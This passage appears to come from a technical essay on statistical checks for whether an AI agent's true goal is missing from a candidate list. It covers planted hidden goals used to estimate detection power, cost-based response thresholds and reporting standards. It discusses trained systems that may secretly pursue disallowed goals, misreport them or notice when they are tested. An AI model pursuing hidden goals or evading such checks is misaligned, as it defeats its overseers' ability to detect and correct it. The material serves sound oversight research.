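Such claims have an advantage over the catch-all. Replying to a reader of her blog post *G.A. Barnard*, Mayo argues that severely ruling out a range of values also rules out every theory, known or unknown, that predicts a value in that range. A match rate below 60% therefore counts against every goal that would lead the agent to pick the red object more often than that, whether or not anyone has thought of it. The reader, Michael Lew, objected that severity is itself calculated within a statistical model and becomes irrelevant if the model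 does. Mayo agrees that someone must check the model separately, and she doesn't claim that a significant result by itself establishes a scientific theory. Concluding that the goal is missing because the match rate is below 60% requires further tests.

### Estimating power with planted goals

Observers can calculate power only for alternatives they can describe, so it does not fully supply what the catch-all lacks. For the catch-all as a whole, w is an average over all unlisted goals, weighted by each goal's probability. Nobody knows those probabilities, so part of Barnard's objection remains.

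Developers can partly remedy this by planting goals. They train systems to pursue known goals, leave those goals off the list, and have observers who don't know them run the usual check. The share of systems the check flags estimates its power to detect a missing goal. If the developers keep the planted goals on the list instead, the share flagged estimates the false-alarm rate, including false alarms caused by a wrong model of how the systems choose actions.

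If the check catches 16 of 20 planted goals, its estimated power is 0.8, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.56 to 0.94. Across that interval, with a prior of 0.3 and α = 0.05, the probability that the true goal is missing is 0.83 to 0.89 after a failed check and 0.03 to 0.16 after a passed one. Uncertainty about power therefore matters much more when the check passes. Showing with 95% confidence that the power is at least 0.95 would require catching all of 59 planted goals.

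The planted goals have to differ from one another. An audit of a single hidden objective, like the one Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran, gives little evidence about other objectives, even if many teams take part.

Planted goals may also be easier to detect than real ones, because people plant goals they can think of and training tends to remove the wrong goals that it can expose. Suppose the check catches 80% of planted goals. Half of all real missing goals resemble the planted ones and are caught at the same rate, while the other half match a candidate in every test situation and are caught only 5% of the time. The average power is then 0.425, and a passed check lowers the probability of a missing goal from 0.30 to 0.21, rather than to the 0.08 implied by the planted goals alone. Developers can reduce this bias by planting goals that fit the training data as well as the listed ones do,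 and by asking outsiders to choose some of them.

### Responding to a failed check

The right response depends on whose goal is missing. A robot that cannot explain its user's behavior is usually missing a legitimate goal from its list, but when people cannot explain a trained system's behavior, the system may be pursuing a goal they would not allow.

*Stopping to ask* makes sense when a pause does little harm and someone knows the answer. A robot's user can usually say what she wants, although Bobu and colleagues note that robots also need better ways to show people what they have learned. Asking a trained system about its own goal is less reliable, because its answer may be wrong and the observers also have to explain why it gave that answer.

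A robot can *disregard the input* if one push or command makes no sense and its current plan is acceptable. This keeps it from learning the wrong lesson, but it is a poor choice if the person is pushing the arm away from her face. There is no safe equivalent for a trained system, because disregarding its unexplained behaviour means ignoring a sign that its true goal may be missing from the list.

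If nobody is available to ask and waiting is dangerous, the observers need a *cautious policy*. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy mention the maximin strategy, which chooses the action with the best worst case. The worst case should cover everything the other agent could do, not just the actions predicted from the listed goals, because those predictions failed the check. The observers may give up a lot by following this strategy if almost any action could end badly.

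*Returning control* to a person makes sense when a robot is helping someone who can do the task herself, as in the shared-autonomy experiments. With a trained system, it means taking control away from the agent that failed the check. People must be able to take over safely, which may be difficult if the system works faster than they do.

None of these responses reveals the missing goal. To find it, the observers have to widen the list and retest on fresh data. They should not count a good fit to the old record as a successful test, because they may have chosen the new goal to fit that record. Mayo quotes Barnard's remark that there is always the rival hypothesis that things had to turn out as they did.

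The food inspector faces the same temptation. Five positive tests favour contaminated strips over an unclean kitchen by 3,125 to 1, but she thought of that explanation only after seeing the results. She can settle the question by using a strip on a dish she knows is clean. Bobu and colleagues also warn that a robot that keeps revising its set of objectives risks overfitting to the latest observations, and that even a complex set may leave something out. While the observers widen the list, they will usually need one of the other responses as well.

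### Weighing false alarms against misses

Observers can decide when to respond by comparing the costs of the two possible mistakes. If an unnecessary response costs F and failing to respond to a missing goal costs M, responding is cheaper on average whenever the probability that the goal is missing exceeds

F / (F + M).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, so the observers in the main example should respond to a failed check and carry on after a passed one. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to about 0.05. The probability that the true goal is missing is still 0.08 after a passed check, so they should take precautions even then. A check would need a power of at least 0.89 to bring that probability below the threshold.

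The cut-off should also depend on the losses from false alarms and misses. In the record with five distinguishing layouts, moving the cut-off for "red" from 29 matches to 31 raises the false-alarm rate from 0.03 to 0.14 and the power from 0.39 to 0.75. If m = 0.3 and the loss is 1 for a false alarm and 20 for a miss, this change reduces the average loss from about 3.7 to 1.6. The cut-off of 29 would give a lower average loss only if the loss from a miss were less than about 0.7.

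When missing goals are rare, most alarms will be false. At a prior of 0.01, even the check with a power of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05 produces alarms that are false 86% of the time. People may learn to ignore the alarms, so it makes sense to start with a response that takes little work, such as rerunning the check on new layouts, and save more demanding responses for failures that persist.

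### What to report

A report of a check should state:

- the candidate goals, with their rewards, the assumed range of β and any other assumptions about how the agent chooses, and whether the observers fixed these before seeing the record;
- the situations they tested, how these differed from training, and what the agent could have known about being tested;
- the diagnostics and cut-offs, and when the observers chose them;
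- the observed value for every candidate, not just whether it passed;
- the false-alarm rate and the power, with the alternatives behind the power estimate and the numbers of planted goals caught and missed;
- the rival explanations that the observers tested, and those they did not;
- the factor by which the result changes the odds of a missing goal, separately from any prior;
- at least one claim that the result does not support, as Mayo recommends;
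- the response, and the costs that justified it.
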